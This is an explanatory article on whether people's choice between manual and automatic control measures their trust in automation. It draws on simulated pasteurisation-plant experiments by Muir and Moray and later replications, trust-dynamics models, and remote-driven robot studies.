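# Choosing manual or automatic control as a measure of trust in automation

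## What does choosing manual or automatic control measure?

Many machines let people do a task by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. A pilot can fly the aircraft manually or engage the autopilot, and a plant operator can set a pump or let a control program set it. Since the late 1980s, psychologists and engineers have treated this choice of mode as evidence of how much people trust the machine. The evidence is easy to collect because a computer can log every press of the switch, but researchers have to infer trust from the logged choices.

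Suppose an operator in a dairy plant has to keep milk flowing through a heater at the right rate. She can set the speed of the feed pump herself or let a controller set it. She leaves the controller on for an hour, until it sets the wrong speed and a batch of milk spoils. She then switches to manual and stays there. This suggests that she has stopped trusting the controller, since the fault came just before the switch and little else in the room changed in that minute, but she may only want to find out what went wrong. Without a fault, the same log entry could have meant that she had learned to run the pump well by watching for an hour, or that her other duties had eased and left her time to run it.

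### An attitude and a behaviour

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose by it. Much of the field has since adopted this definition. Trust would not be at issue if the operator knew exactly when the controller would fail, or if spoiled milk had no consequences.

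Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, whose 1995 definition of trust Lee and See called the most widely accepted, defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which is closer to an intention than an attitude. Some writers equated trust with the risky act itself. Lee and See separated these ideas using a framework from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. In this framework, trust is an attitude. Reliance, which means using the automation or acting on its output, is a behaviour, and so is choosing manual or automatic control. Defining trust as the behaviour means counting every change in behaviour as a change in trust, including changes caused by workload (the mental effort the task takes) or self-confidence (a person's belief in their ability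 to do the task manually).

Authors use different terms. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, calls the use of automation "dependence" and reserves "reliance" for cases where an alarm system stays silent and the person accepts that all is well. Patton also distinguishes discretionary automation, which a person can switch on or off, from static or always-on automation, which a person can only choose whether to follow. The pump controller is discretionary. An aid that marks suspicious bags at an airport is always-on if the screener can ignore its marks but cannot turn it off. Patton suspects that switching automation on and following its advice have partly different causes. If so, findings about one may not apply to the other.

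Many machines offer several levels of automation, from giving advice to carrying out the whole task, so choosing a mode can mean choosing how much of the task the machine does. Lee and See admit that treating reliance as a matter of on or off is a simplification. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) warn in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of methods, that turning down a recommendation and taking control from a system that acts by itself may involve quite different decisions. It may therefore make no sense to compare how often people do each.

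A choice can also be right or wrong for the task, whatever the operator's attitude. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished misuse, which is relying on automation when one should not, from disuse, which is not using it when it would help. Lee and See give examples of both. After the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. Whether the dairy operator's switch counts as disuse depends on how well the controller performs after the fault compared with her, not on how she feels about it. Too much trust tends to lead to misuse and too little to disuse, but an operator who fully trusts the controller may still not use it because she never finds time to set it up.

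### From the machine's record to the switch

Psychologists call trust an intervening variable, an inner state between what happens to people and what they do, which observers can only infer. According to *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a literature review for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, researchers could in theory infer air traffic controllers' trust from how the controllers work with a system. They would first have to establish unequivocally how the measures of the controllers' work relate to the automation.

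Researchers who infer trust from an operator's choice of manual or automatic control assume a chain of causes. The operator judges from the machine's record how trustworthy it is, that judgement leads her to trust it, and trust makes her willing to take a risk. If she is willing enough, she leaves the pump under automatic control. The researcher observes this choice and infers the earlier steps from it. Kohn and colleagues describe the steps using Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's model of trust within organisations, and they sort about thirty measures by the part of the model each one captures.

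| Part of the model | For the pump operator | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived trustworthiness | Her view of how well the controller works and what it is for | Questionnaires before or during the task |
| Propensity to trust | Her general readiness to trust, which she brings with her | Questionnaires before the task |
| Trust | Her attitude to this controller while she works with it | Questionnaires; bodily signals such as eye movements and brain activity |
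| Perceived risk | What she thinks she could lose if a batch spoils | Outside the scope of the review |
| Risk-taking | Leaving the pump to the controller | Behaviour |
| Outcome | Good or spoiled milk, which changes her view of the controller | Seldom used as a measure of trust |

Only one of the six parts is trust. Mode choice belongs under risk-taking, and Kohn and colleagues concede that behavioural measures are not strictly measures of trust, though they are commonly called that. They sorted most of the measures by their own judgement, because few of the people who devised them had said which part they meant to measure.

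The model fits machines imperfectly. Mayer and his co-authors held that people judge one another's trustworthiness by ability, benevolence and integrity, but a pump controller has no benevolence. Lee and See replaced these with performance (how well the automation is doing), process (how it works) and purpose (why somebody built it). People also weigh their trust against the risk they perceive, so the operator might leave the controller on for an ordinary batch and take over for an expensive one, even though her trust hasn't changed. People can also take a risk without trust, by handing a task to a machine simply as a gamble.

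### Where other causes enter

Some of the other causes act before trust has formed, by affecting what the operator can see of the controller and so how she judges it. A pump controller shows its behaviour only while it is running the pump, so an operator who stays in manual won't see that it has been repaired. The display also matters, because it may show what the controller is doing and why, or only that it is on.

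Other factors act between trust and the intention to use the machine. Lee and See include workload, perceived risk, self-confidence and the effort of engaging the automation, which can outweigh the benefit of using it. Curiosity is another factor, since people sometimes change mode to learn how the system behaves, even though they know output will suffer. After deciding on a mode, the operator may still run out of time or set the controls wrongly, in which case the log records a mode she didn't intend.

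Self-confidence differs from the rest because the operator is choosing between the controller and herself. Even if she thinks little of the controller, she has good reason to hand over the pump if she thinks less of her own skill. She also has good reason to keep it when she trusts the controller a good deal but trusts herself more. Researchers therefore often subtract the self-confidence rating from the trust rating and try to predict the choice from the difference.

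Mode choice also affects trust, in what Lee and See describe as a closed loop. Suppose two operators start with nearly equal trust in a controller, one with just enough to switch it on and the other with slightly too little. The first watches it work, and her trust grows. The second stays in manual and sees nothing that could change her mind, and her trust may even fall. An hour later, their logs look like those of someone who trusts the controller and someone who doesn't. A very small difference in trust can thus produce a large difference in mode choice, which makes mode choice a poor guide to how much operators differ in trust.

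### What the switch offers over a questionnaire

Researchers mostly measure trust by asking people about it. The most common measure Kohn and colleagues found was a scale the experimenters had made up themselves, often a single question about how much the participant trusts the system. But a questionnaire interrupts the task, which can alter it and harm performance, so experimenters rarely ask and miss what happens in between. If they wait until the end, they have to rely on participants' memory.

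Operators already switch modes as part of the task, so the experimenter only has to log the switches and can do so throughout the session without interrupting it. The choice also has consequences, unlike a rating on a seven-point scale. An operator who picks the wrong mode spoils the milk or, in experiments that pay for performance, loses part of her bonus.

Some of this gain disappears in the analysis. Researchers usually reduce the record to a proportion, so a participant who relies on the machine four times out of five gets a "trust rate" of 0.8. That figure doesn't show whether the one refusal came right after a fault, the timing that made the dairy operator's switch look like lost trust.

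Inferring why an operator chose manual or automatic control is also harder than recording the choice. Kohn and colleagues describe this as an example of the inverse problem, in which different causes can produce the same behaviour and the cause can't be identified from the behaviour alone. An operator who distrusts the controller may still leave it on because she has no attention to spare for the pump. Kohn and colleagues advise researchers to collect trust ratings alongside the behaviour to check whether trust influenced it. This check matters because Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, found only a low average correlation between trust ratings and behaviour across people.

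### Handing over and leaving on

Kohn and colleagues list nine behavioural measures, including how often people agree with a machine's advice, how long they take to decide, and whether they check its work. Mode choice appears in the list under several names. Giving the machine a task one could do oneself is delegation, taking the task back is intervention, and letting the machine run without interfering is passive reliance.

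Kohn and colleagues regard delegation as a stronger signal of trust than passive reliance. Someone who delegates chooses to give up control and accepts that the machine may fail, so in their view she must trust it more than she trusts her own ability. An operator may leave a machine on without deciding to, because she is busy or has forgotten about it. Taking over, like delegating, is deliberate. Lee and Moray proposed that people dislike switching between modes, and Kohn and colleagues infer that an operator who takes over must feel enough distrust to overcome that reluctance.

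Switching to automatic control is better evidence of trust than leaving it on, because fewer states of mind lead to an act than to doing nothing. But if delegation shows only that operators trust the controller more than themselves, a nervous beginner may delegate with very little trust. Operators may also deliberately hand over the pump because they are overloaded, not because they trust the controller. The record also depends on the switch's starting position, since an operator who prefers automatic control has to turn it on if it starts off, but if it starts on, the same operator does nothing and the log shows no choice.

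### Muir's theory

The idea of inferring trust from how operators use controls predates Kohn and colleagues' scheme. In 1975 the engineer Thomas Sheridan suggested that trust might mediate people's relationships with automation as it does their relationships with each other. Bonnie Muir, who did her doctoral work in Neville Moray's group at Toronto, developed this suggestion into a theory in papers published in 1987 and 1994. The EUROCONTROL review dates the start of empirical research on the subject to her work.

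Muir combined two accounts of trust between people. The first, by Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, describes trust between close partners as growing in stages, from predictability to dependability to faith. Predictability concerns specific behaviour, such as the controller giving the same pump speed under the same conditions. Dependability is a judgement of character, such as the belief that the controller will keep working well when conditions are bad. Faith goes beyond the evidence, to situations that neither partner has yet faced. The second account, by Bernard Barber, describes trust as the expectation that others will do their jobs competently and put our interests before their own.

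She predicted that trust in a machine would develop through the same stages. Lee and See later disputed the fixed order. A new operator who has read what the controller is for but has never seen it run can judge it only by its purpose, so something like faith may have to come first.

Muir's practical concern was calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. In 1987 she recommended making a machine's decisions easier to follow, telling users how reliable it is and correcting their false beliefs in training. She also wanted the human to have clear authority over which tasks the machine gets. In 1994 she added that designers should take special care to limit errors in new systems, because distrust is hard to undo. Better calibration improves the division of work only if operators switch between manual and automatic control as their trust changes. Muir and Moray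 (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, tested the theory with operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant, who could run its pump by hand or leave it to a controller.

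## What did the first experiments find?

Later researchers reused and adapted Muir and Moray's simulated plant. Jieun Lee rebuilt it at the University of Tsukuba in Japan to repeat the original experiment, and describes it in detail in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020).

### The pasteurisation plant

Raw milk flows into a main vat, and a pump sends it through a heater, where steam warms it. A three-way valve then directs the milk according to its temperature. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius counts as pasteurised and goes to the output vat. Hotter milk has burned and is discarded, while cooler milk returns to the main vat to be heated again.

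The operator managed both the pump and the steam. In Jieun Lee's version, only the pump had an automatic mode. In manual mode, the operator typed in a target pump rate, and in automatic mode, a controller matched the pump rate to the rate at which raw milk entered the plant. The operator set the temperature and flow of the steam by hand. The operator also had to keep the main vat at around 500 litres, and the plant crashed if the vat ran empty. The screen displayed a score, which was the share of the milk leaving the main vat that ended up pasteurised. Muir and Moray also paid their operators a bonus.

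The pump could have two kinds of fault. A control fault made it run at a different rate from the one requested, and a display fault made the screen show the wrong rate. Each could be constant or variable. In the replication, which followed the original design, a constant fault added 10 per cent and a variable fault added random error. For the pump's control, the random error had a standard deviation of 2 per cent of the target. The control and the display could each be exact, have a constant error or have a variable error, which gives nine versions of the plant. Each operator in the replication did four runs on each version.

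After every run, the operators marked 100-millimetre lines to rate their overall trust in the pump and its competence, predictability and dependability. They also rated its ability to cope with future situations, which served as the measure of faith. The researchers therefore had a trust rating for each run but none for the moment when an operator switched between manual and automatic control. The computer logged the score, the number of manual pump adjustments and the share of time the pump spent in automatic.

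The design has a weakness as a test of whether distrust leads to manual control, because operators who distrusted the pump had no assurance that running it by hand would go better. The fault was in how the pump responded to a target, so the pump might still have run 10 per cent fast under manual control. In the replication, the experimenter warned operators that equipment problems could make manual or automatic control less effective.

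### Muir and Moray's six operators

Muir and Moray ran two experiments with very few people. Jieun Lee reports that the experiment repeated in the replication had six. The operators were graduate students who either studied engineering or had experience of process control or thermodynamics. They trained for at least seven sessions and until their average score reached 80 per cent, so they were practised when they chose between manual and automatic control.

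Muir and Moray found that operators' trust rested mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence lowered it, even one that did not affect the plant's overall performance. According to Jieun Lee's summary of the original results, trust was highest when the pump followed its target exactly, lower when it had a constant error and lowest when the error varied. Errors in the display followed the same pattern. An operator who notices that a pump always runs 10 per cent fast can ask for a little less, but nobody can correct for an error that changes at random. Muir and Moray found that trust generally changed very little with experience, but it did grow from run to run when the pump was accurate or had a constant error. It did not grow when the error varied.

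When one function of the pump gave operators reason for doubt, they also lost trust in its other function, but not in an independent automatic component of the same plant or in other plants. Jieun Lee notes that the original experiment found no significant effect for the three-way valve, and therefore asked the new operators only about the pump. If distrust stays with the faulty component, an operator in a plant with several controllers may take over one and leave the others in automatic. A single figure for "time in automatic" would not show which controller the operator distrusted.

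Muir had predicted that operators' trust would be based first on predictability, then on dependability, and finally on faith. She and Moray tested this by checking which of the three ratings best predicted overall trust at successive points in the operators' experience. They found the reverse order, with faith the best predictor at first and predictability the best predictor at the end.

Muir and Moray reported a high positive correlation between operators' trust in the automation and their use of it. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and preferred to do the task by hand when they didn't. They also monitored the automation less when they trusted it more. Monitoring gives researchers a second behavioural sign of trust, which can change while the mode stays the same. For example, an operator may leave the pump in automatic all afternoon but check it every few seconds.

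The figures behind these findings are hard to interpret. Patton, who collected published correlations between trust and behaviour, lists two for Muir and Moray's operators, −.16 and .71, each from six people. Patton labels both "use" without stating which experiment or which measure of use each comes from. Only the .71 fits what Muir and Moray reported about use. Patton also lists a correlation of −.41 between trust and monitoring, again from six people.

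Six people are too few to estimate any of these values precisely. If each operator contributes one pair of numbers, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation of .71 runs from about −.24 to .97, and the interval for −.16 runs from about −.86 to .75. These ranges overlap so much that the two results do not contradict each other. The finding on monitoring has some independent support from John Lee's 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, which was based on four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Lee also found that operators checked untrusted automation more often.

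### How trust fell and recovered

Lee and Moray (1992) ran their experiment after Muir and Moray's and used Muir's questionnaire, but published four years earlier. They wanted to know how trust changes over time, and whether operators' control strategies change with it.

Their plant gave operators more to decide. It had two pumps and a heater, and the operator could run each manually or automatically, according to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021). Participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, the experimenters introduced a fault that stopped a pump from responding accurately.

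Trust rose mildly while the pump worked, dropped sharply after each fault, and did not recover immediately. John Lee reports that both passing and continuing faults affected trust over several trials. According to Jieun Lee, who reviewed the experiment, trust was lowest when the fault first appeared and could recover while the fault continued, though not to its earlier level.

Lee and Moray used a regression model to identify what caused the changes in trust, and then described the changes over time with what they called a trust transfer function. In engineering, a transfer function relates a system's output to its input. Here the inputs are the plant's production and its faults, and the output is the operator's trust. Yang and colleagues explain that the model predicts trust on each trial from three things: trust on the previous trial, how much milk the plant pasteurised, and whether a fault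 occurred. A simplified version looks like this:

T(t) = a × T(t−1) + b × P(t) − c × F(t) + random variation

T(t) is trust after trial t, and P(t) is production on that trial. F(t) is 1 if there was a fault on that trial and 0 otherwise. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the operator's trust carries over from one trial to the next. Suppose that a is 0.8 and that a fault lowers trust by four points (both figures are invented). If the plant then works normally, 3.2 points of the loss remain after one more trial, about 2.6 after two and 1.3 after five. So the operator's rating on any trial depends partly on faults that ended some time ago.

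In this simplified version, a continuing fault would reduce trust until it settled at a lower level. Something else must therefore cause the recovery that Jieun Lee describes. The cause may be higher production, which raises trust in the model, because operators who learn to work around a faulty pump will pasteurise more milk.

This carry-over makes it harder to infer trust from the mode. Two operators can be running identical pumps with identical production, and one may still be in manual because of a fault twenty minutes earlier. Her choice reflects her trust, but it is a poor guide to how the pump is working now. A researcher who compares each trial's mode only with that trial's performance would miss the effect of the earlier fault.

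The first experiments did not consistently find that people chose automatic control more when they trusted it more. Patton lists three correlations between trust and use from Lee and Moray's experiment, −.23, −.18 and −.17, each from 18 people. With so few people, none of these differs reliably from zero, but they show no sign of the strong positive relation that Muir and Moray had reported.

Correlations across people can miss a link between trust and the choice of control within each person. An operator whose trust falls from nine to seven may switch to manual, yet still report more trust than a colleague who stays in automatic at five. Lee and Moray closely studied what operators did after faults and proposed that the choice depends on both operators' trust in the controller and their confidence in their ability to control the system manually. They developed this idea further in 1994.

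### Handing over to a machine or to a person

Muir based her theory on accounts of trust between people, which raises the question of whether people decide to hand work to automation in the same way as to another person. To compare the two, Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), in *The dynamics of trust*, ran two simulated process-control experiments in which participants could hand tasks to automation or, in an equivalent situation, to a supposed human partner.

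In the first experiment, trust was related to the division of work in the same way for human and automated partners, but a given difference in trust went with a smaller difference in how much work people handed over when the partner was human. Researchers therefore cannot assume that the link between trust and delegation is equally strong for both kinds of partner.

In the second experiment, how much people handed to a human partner depended crucially on how trustworthy they thought that partner would judge them to be. An operator might keep a task, for instance, because she worries that giving it away will make her look unreliable. Lewandowsky and his co-authors found no such influence when the partner was automation. In this respect, the choice between manual and automatic control is easier to interpret than delegation between colleagues, although other people can still judge the operator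 for using the machine.

### The replication

Muir ran her experiments in the late 1980s, when few people used automation outside work. In *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021), Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated the procedure with students who had grown up with far more automation. The lead author, Jieun Lee, describes the experiment in more detail in her 2020 thesis, which also reports a second replication.

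Twelve male students at Tsukuba took part in the first experiment. They completed the training, worked through the nine versions of the plant and filled in a Japanese translation of Muir and Moray's questionnaire after every run. Three failed to keep enough milk in the main vat and crashed the plant, so the analysis covers the other nine students.

Lee and colleagues did not reproduce the order in which trust had developed in the original study. They found that dependability was the best predictor of overall trust throughout. Jieun Lee's thesis gives the figures for four points, from the first use of the automatic pump to the last run on the fault-free plant. At each point, dependability accounted for 86 to 92 per cent of the variation in overall trust, and neither faith nor predictability accounted for more.

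Competence was also no longer the best predictor. Responsibility, meaning how far the pump performed the task it was designed to do in the system, predicted better in eight of the nine versions of the plant. This result is weaker than it looks, because ratings of competence and responsibility correlated at .79, and with a correlation that high, small differences in a small sample can determine which one predicts better.

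In the replication, display faults reliably lowered trust, but control faults, which had lowered it in the original, had no reliable overall effect. Trust averaged 83 out of 100 with an accurate display and 75 with one that varied at random. This moderate difference shows that operators can lose trust in a pump because of a faulty display, even when their control of the pump is unaffected.

The relation between trust and use reappeared, but it was weaker than Muir and Moray had described. Trust correlated at .31 with the share of time in automatic and at −.48 with the number of manual adjustments. Both figures come from 324 runs by nine people, 36 runs each. Runs by the same person resemble one another, so these provide much weaker evidence than 324 independent runs would.

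The replication atlas kept by FORRT, a project that promotes open and reproducible research, lists this replication as "failed". That is fair for Muir and Moray's stages of trust, but less so for the link between trust and use, since the correlation was at least in the same direction as in the original study.

### Why did the new operators use automatic control more?

The two groups differed most in their choice of mode. The original operators kept the pump in automatic 11.67 per cent of the time, and the new operators 63.87 per cent. They made similar numbers of manual adjustments, about 30 and 27 on average.

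Neither average describes a typical operator. In the replication, three of the nine operators ran the pump only by hand and three ran it only in automatic, so the remaining three must have averaged more than 90 per cent. The original average was 11.67 per cent, but one of the six operators staying in automatic throughout would have been enough to produce an average of 16.7 per cent.

Faults had little to do with which mode participants chose. Across the nine versions of the replication plant, average time in automatic stayed between 60 and 68 per cent, and eight of the original twelve participants mostly chose automatic from the start of training to the end of the experiment. They seem to have settled on a way of working early. The three operators who used only automatic gave higher trust ratings than the three who used only manual. Jieun Lee calls that difference significant but reports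 p-values above .4, and groups of three are hardly large enough to give a clear answer.

Jieun Lee also reports an enormous difference between the original study and the replication, of more than 23 standard deviations. The calculation evidently used the averages for the nine versions of the plant, which hardly varied, rather than individual operators, who varied a great deal. The result is evidence that the difference was consistent across versions of the plant, but not that it would appear with another group of students.

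The second replication gives reason for caution. It used the same reprogrammed plant at the same university, with six women and six men, all engineering students. Each completed one run per version instead of four, and two of them crashed the plant.

| | Muir and Moray | First replication | Second replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 12, of whom 9 analysed | 12, of whom 10 analysed |
| Field of study | Engineering | 7 of 12 in engineering | Engineering |
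| Bonus | Yes | No | No |
| Average score | 97.3% | 93.6% | 87.5% |
| Time in automatic | 11.67% | 63.87% | 26.86% |
| Correlation of trust with automatic use | −.16 and .71 (measure unclear) | .31, over 324 runs | .09, over 90 runs |

Jieun Lee suggests that people had become more used to automation by 2018. That may explain part of the rise, but it cannot explain why automatic use fell by more than half between two groups of students at the same university within a couple of years. An engineering education is no better an explanation, since seven of the twelve students in the first replication were also engineers. Chance could account for much of the difference, because operators tend to use one mode almost exclusively. In a group of ten, each person who prefers manual control lowers the average by up to ten points, so the gap of 37 points amounts to about four people.

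The interface may also explain why the results differed from the original. The pump in the replications ran at 20 litres a second by default, while the screen in Muir and Moray's paper showed 80. A 10 per cent fault would therefore have changed the reading by 2 litres a second in the replications and 8 in the original, and smaller changes are easier to overlook. Nine of the twelve students in the first replication noticed that something was wrong, but they could not tell control faults from display faults. Operators who don't know what is wrong with the pump have less reason to control it manually.

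The original operators may also have had better reasons to trust themselves. They had graduate-level knowledge of engineering, some had experience of process control, and they averaged 97.3 per cent while running the pump mostly by hand. In interviews after the first replication, students said they had found the task challenging and expected the automatic pump to give them a better score. They may have chosen it because they doubted their own skill, whatever they thought of the controller. The bonus could have strengthened the original operators' preference for manual control, if they believed they could earn more that way.

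Jieun Lee also mentions culture, citing research in which Japanese participants showed less general trust in other people than Americans did. If that difference extended to machines, we would expect less use of automatic control in Tsukuba than in Muir's laboratory in Toronto, but the first replication found far more.

In the second replication, Jieun Lee asked participants about the automatic controller after they first used it. Ten of the eleven who answered said they would like to use it, for convenience and a better score. Six of the eleven then ran the pump by hand during the experiment.

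## What forms can the choice take in an experiment?

Operators of the pasteurisation plant could change mode whenever they liked. In other experiments, people can choose only at set moments, have more than two modes to choose from, or pick between two finished results.

| Format | What researchers record | What it can show about trust | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free switching during a continuous task | The time and direction of every switch | Whether people leave automatic after a fault and return after a repair | Some people never switch, and others switch for reasons unrelated to trust |
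| A choice before each trial | The mode on each trial | How the last few results affect the next choice | People can't change their minds during a trial, and may repeat a choice from habit |
| One binding choice per block | One mode for a whole series of trials | Which mode people prefer when they have to live with the result | Very few observations, and none of reactions to faults |
| Choosing among several levels | The level in use, and the size of each change | How much of the task people will give up | Levels differ in effort and authority as well as in the trust they require |
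| Deciding whose result counts for payment | Whether people pick their own result or the machine's | Whether people think the machine did better than they did | It measures a comparison, and nobody hands over control |
| Intervening or taking over | Whether and when people step in | When people are no longer willing to let the machine continue | People may fail to step in because they weren't watching |

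### When people choose and what they give up

Free switching produces the most detailed record, because the researcher can match each switch to what the machine was doing at the time. For example, the researcher can distinguish a switch to manual ten seconds after a fault from one made when the machine was running normally. But the method provides no switches to analyze for people who stay in one mode throughout, as six of the nine operators did in the first replication of Muir and Moray's experiment.

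People also switch because the task changes. Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021), in *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, had 20 people steer a simulated rescue robot by joypad or let it navigate by itself. In each trial, artificial noise disturbed the robot's distance sensor for 30 seconds, which made its autonomous navigation worse. At another point, the driver had to compare pairs of pictures for 30 seconds, which left less attention for steering. A driver who switches to autonomous navigation when the pictures appear doesn't necessarily trust the robot more than before.

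In some experiments, participants choose manual or automatic control before each trial, so everyone decides equally often. De Vries, Midden and Bouwhuis used this format in a 2003 study of route planning. Participants don't know how the machine will do on the coming trial, so they have to rely on what they expect of it, and trust is an expectation of this kind. Researchers can also check whether a failure on one trial makes manual control more likely on the next. However, a participant who faces the same choice fifty times may just repeat her last answer.

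Experimenters can make each choice matter more by having it hold for a whole block of trials. Suppose the dairy operator has to decide in the morning who will run the pump until lunch. A wrong decision could ruin several batches, so she has good reason to think about it. But the researcher gets only one observation from the morning. If the controller fails at ten o'clock and she wishes she could take over, the log won't include that wish. The researcher also can't distinguish an operator who slightly preferred the controller from one who never considered doing the work herself.

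When participants choose whether their own result or the machine's counts for payment, both have usually done the task already. Choosing the machine's result then saves no effort, so workload is not a reason to choose it. The choice depends mainly on how participants think the two performances compare. A participant with a low opinion of the machine should still choose its result if she thinks she did even worse.

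When a machine is already running, researchers can record whether and when a person steps in. They also need to record who started each change of mode, because in some systems the machine can change modes too. For half of the participants in Chiou and colleagues' experiment, the robot's software could also switch modes, so a log of modes alone would not have shown which switches the participants chose. Researchers who use *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery*, a computer test in which people do several tasks at once, can let participants hand over a task voluntarily or can force the handover, but only voluntary handovers are evidence of trust.

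### Turning the log into scores

When operators can switch freely between manual and automatic control, researchers can calculate several scores from the log. Two of these are the share of the run spent in automatic and the number of switches in either direction. Researchers can also measure how long an operator takes to switch to manual after a fault begins, and how long she takes to return to automatic after the repair.

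Suppose two operators each do a 20-minute run with a fault from minute 10 to minute 12. Operator A stays in automatic until the fault starts, switches to manual at once and goes back to automatic at minute 15. Operator B uses manual for the last minute of every four, perhaps to stay in practice.

| Score | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time in automatic | 75% | 75% |
| Number of switches | 2 | 9 |
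| Delay before switching after the fault | None | 1 minute |
| Delay before switching back after the repair | 3 minutes | None |
| Minutes in manual before and after the fault began | 0 and 5 | 2 and 3 |

Both operators score 75 per cent automatic, but only A reacted to the fault. In the first ten minutes, when nothing was wrong, B was already switching to manual for one minute in every four. One of these regular minutes happened to start just after the fault and end just as the pump recovered, so judged by the delays alone, B noticed the fault almost as fast as A and regained trust sooner. B's time in manual also rises from two minutes to three after the fault, but only because ten minutes do not divide evenly into cycles of four. To see who reacted, a researcher needs the timing of every switch and a stretch without faults for comparison.

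An operator who never switches has no delay to measure, and if the researcher leaves such operators out, the group will seem quicker to react than it was. The delay before switching back to automatic also includes the time an operator in manual control needs to discover the repair, so a long delay can mean lasting distrust or only that the operator didn't know about the repair.

### Choosing among several levels

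Sauer, Chavaillaz and colleagues ran a series of experiments in which participants worked on a computer simulation of a complex work environment and could freely change the level of automation. *How operators make use of wide-choice adaptable automation* (2017) combines the data from five of these experiments, which had a total of 154 participants and offered up to six levels.

About 95 per cent of the operators spent more than half their time at a single level. That figure would be uninformative in an experiment with two modes, because everybody has to spend at least half the time in one of them. But with six levels, an operator who used them all equally would spend about 17 per cent of the time at each. Operators strongly preferred the middle of the range to either end. Most seldom changed level, and their changes were usually small.

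In one of the group's experiments, 40 people trained for three hours on a process-control simulation with six levels of automation. During training, the automation was either fully reliable or right only half the time. They then worked for two and a half hours with a system that was either 100 or 60 per cent reliable. Most chose a level at which the machine did most of the work but they kept the authority to decide. The less reliable system lowered their performance and self-confidence, but reliability hardly changed the level they chose. Patton describes a similar result in the small literature on automation that people can switch on or off, where accuracy does not seem to affect whether they use it.

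The level people choose may therefore reflect their working style more than their judgement of the machine. But people may also respond to poor reliability without changing level. For example, an operator who has the final say can reject more of the machine's proposals or check them more carefully. A log of levels would not show this, so researchers who use the format should also record what people do with the machine's output.

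Some people may want more automation because they find it hard to concentrate. In *Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* (2019), people had to detect targets by sight and sound. Some could choose among four levels of automation, while others had to use a fixed one. Those who were less able to direct their attention (weaker attentional control) preferred higher levels. People performed better when the experimenters set the level for them, so the level people choose isn't necessarily the one they perform best with.

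### Driving a robot that misreads signs

In most early experiments on mode choice, people supervised simulated plants. Desai, Medvedev and colleagues instead had people drive a real robot by remote control, and made the robot less reliable partway through some runs (*Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, 2012). Holly Yanco, Munjal Desai and colleagues describe the method and several follow-up experiments in a chapter of *Robust Intelligence and Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Mittu, Sofge and colleagues, 2016).

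The driver watched the robot's camera pictures on a screen and steered the robot along a route of about 61 metres around five boxes in a hallway. Each box had a label with an instruction to pass on the left, pass on the right or make a U-turn. The researchers told drivers that the robot got the same instructions from a barcode, and that it might misread the code and pass the next box on the wrong side. They had actually programmed the robot's path, including its mistakes, so that every driver faced the same errors. Drivers also had to look for four mock victims and, in the first experiment, respond to simulated temperature and carbon dioxide readings.

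The robot had two modes. In the fully autonomous mode, it ignored the driver and followed its programmed path. In the robot-assisted mode, the driver had much of the control and could easily override the robot. The researchers decided against a purely manual mode because they wanted drivers to know at all times what the robot was about to do. Drivers who left the fully autonomous mode therefore still had the robot's help, so their choice is weaker evidence of distrust than turning off a pump controller.

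Each driver completed five runs, and the robot was reliable throughout the first. The other four runs each had a different pattern of reliability, in an order that varied between drivers. In one of these the robot was reliable throughout, and in the other three its reliability dropped at different stages. Each unreliable stretch covered about a third of the course, and the robot worked well at the start of every run.

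Drivers could earn a gift card worth up to 30 dollars, with 10 dollars for taking part, up to 10 for their average performance and up to 10 for speed. Each run was scored from 0 to 100. Drivers lost 20 points for each wrong turn, which meant passing a box on the wrong side, and 10 for each victim they missed. The second wrong turn also added 60 seconds to the recorded time, the third added 120 and the fourth 240. A driver who made three wrong turns therefore had three minutes added to her time and scored at most 40, when she needed 50 for a speed bonus. Drivers knew what counted towards the score but not the formula.

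These penalties were the same in both modes, so drivers had a reason to choose whichever mode they expected to work better. The penalties also gave drivers something to lose, without which the choice would not have involved trust.

### What the robot's drivers did

The drops in reliability affected the drivers' trust, how often they switched, and when. Chiou and colleagues report that after the robot became reliable again, Desai's drivers took longer to return to full autonomy than they had taken to leave it. Unreliable stretches early in a run had the most lasting effect. According to Yanco and colleagues, they lowered trust at once and slowed its recovery for the rest of the run.

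In *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes* (2012), Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues used the data to look for signs of falling trust that a robot could detect without asking questions. After every wrong turn, the drivers had heard a spoken warning giving the number of errors so far and the penalty. Kaniarasu and colleagues measured the time from the latest warning to the next switch, and counted the warnings a driver had heard since her previous switch.

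In the runs with unreliable stretches, only 39 of 400 switches were responses to a warning. Some of the other 361 may also have been related to reliability, because a driver who saw the robot misread a label could take over before it made the turn and so never hear a warning. A researcher who counted only warned switches would analyse about a tenth of the drivers' decisions.

Among drivers who did switch after a warning, those who had received more warnings trusted the robot less (correlation −.40) but spent more of their time in full autonomy (correlation .42). Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that when a robot keeps failing, drivers can't tell its mistakes from their own, so they settle for the mode that is easier to use. More time in full autonomy could also cause more warnings, since an unreliable robot makes more wrong turns when left in that mode. Under either explanation, a high share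 of time in autonomy would be a poor sign of trust in this group.

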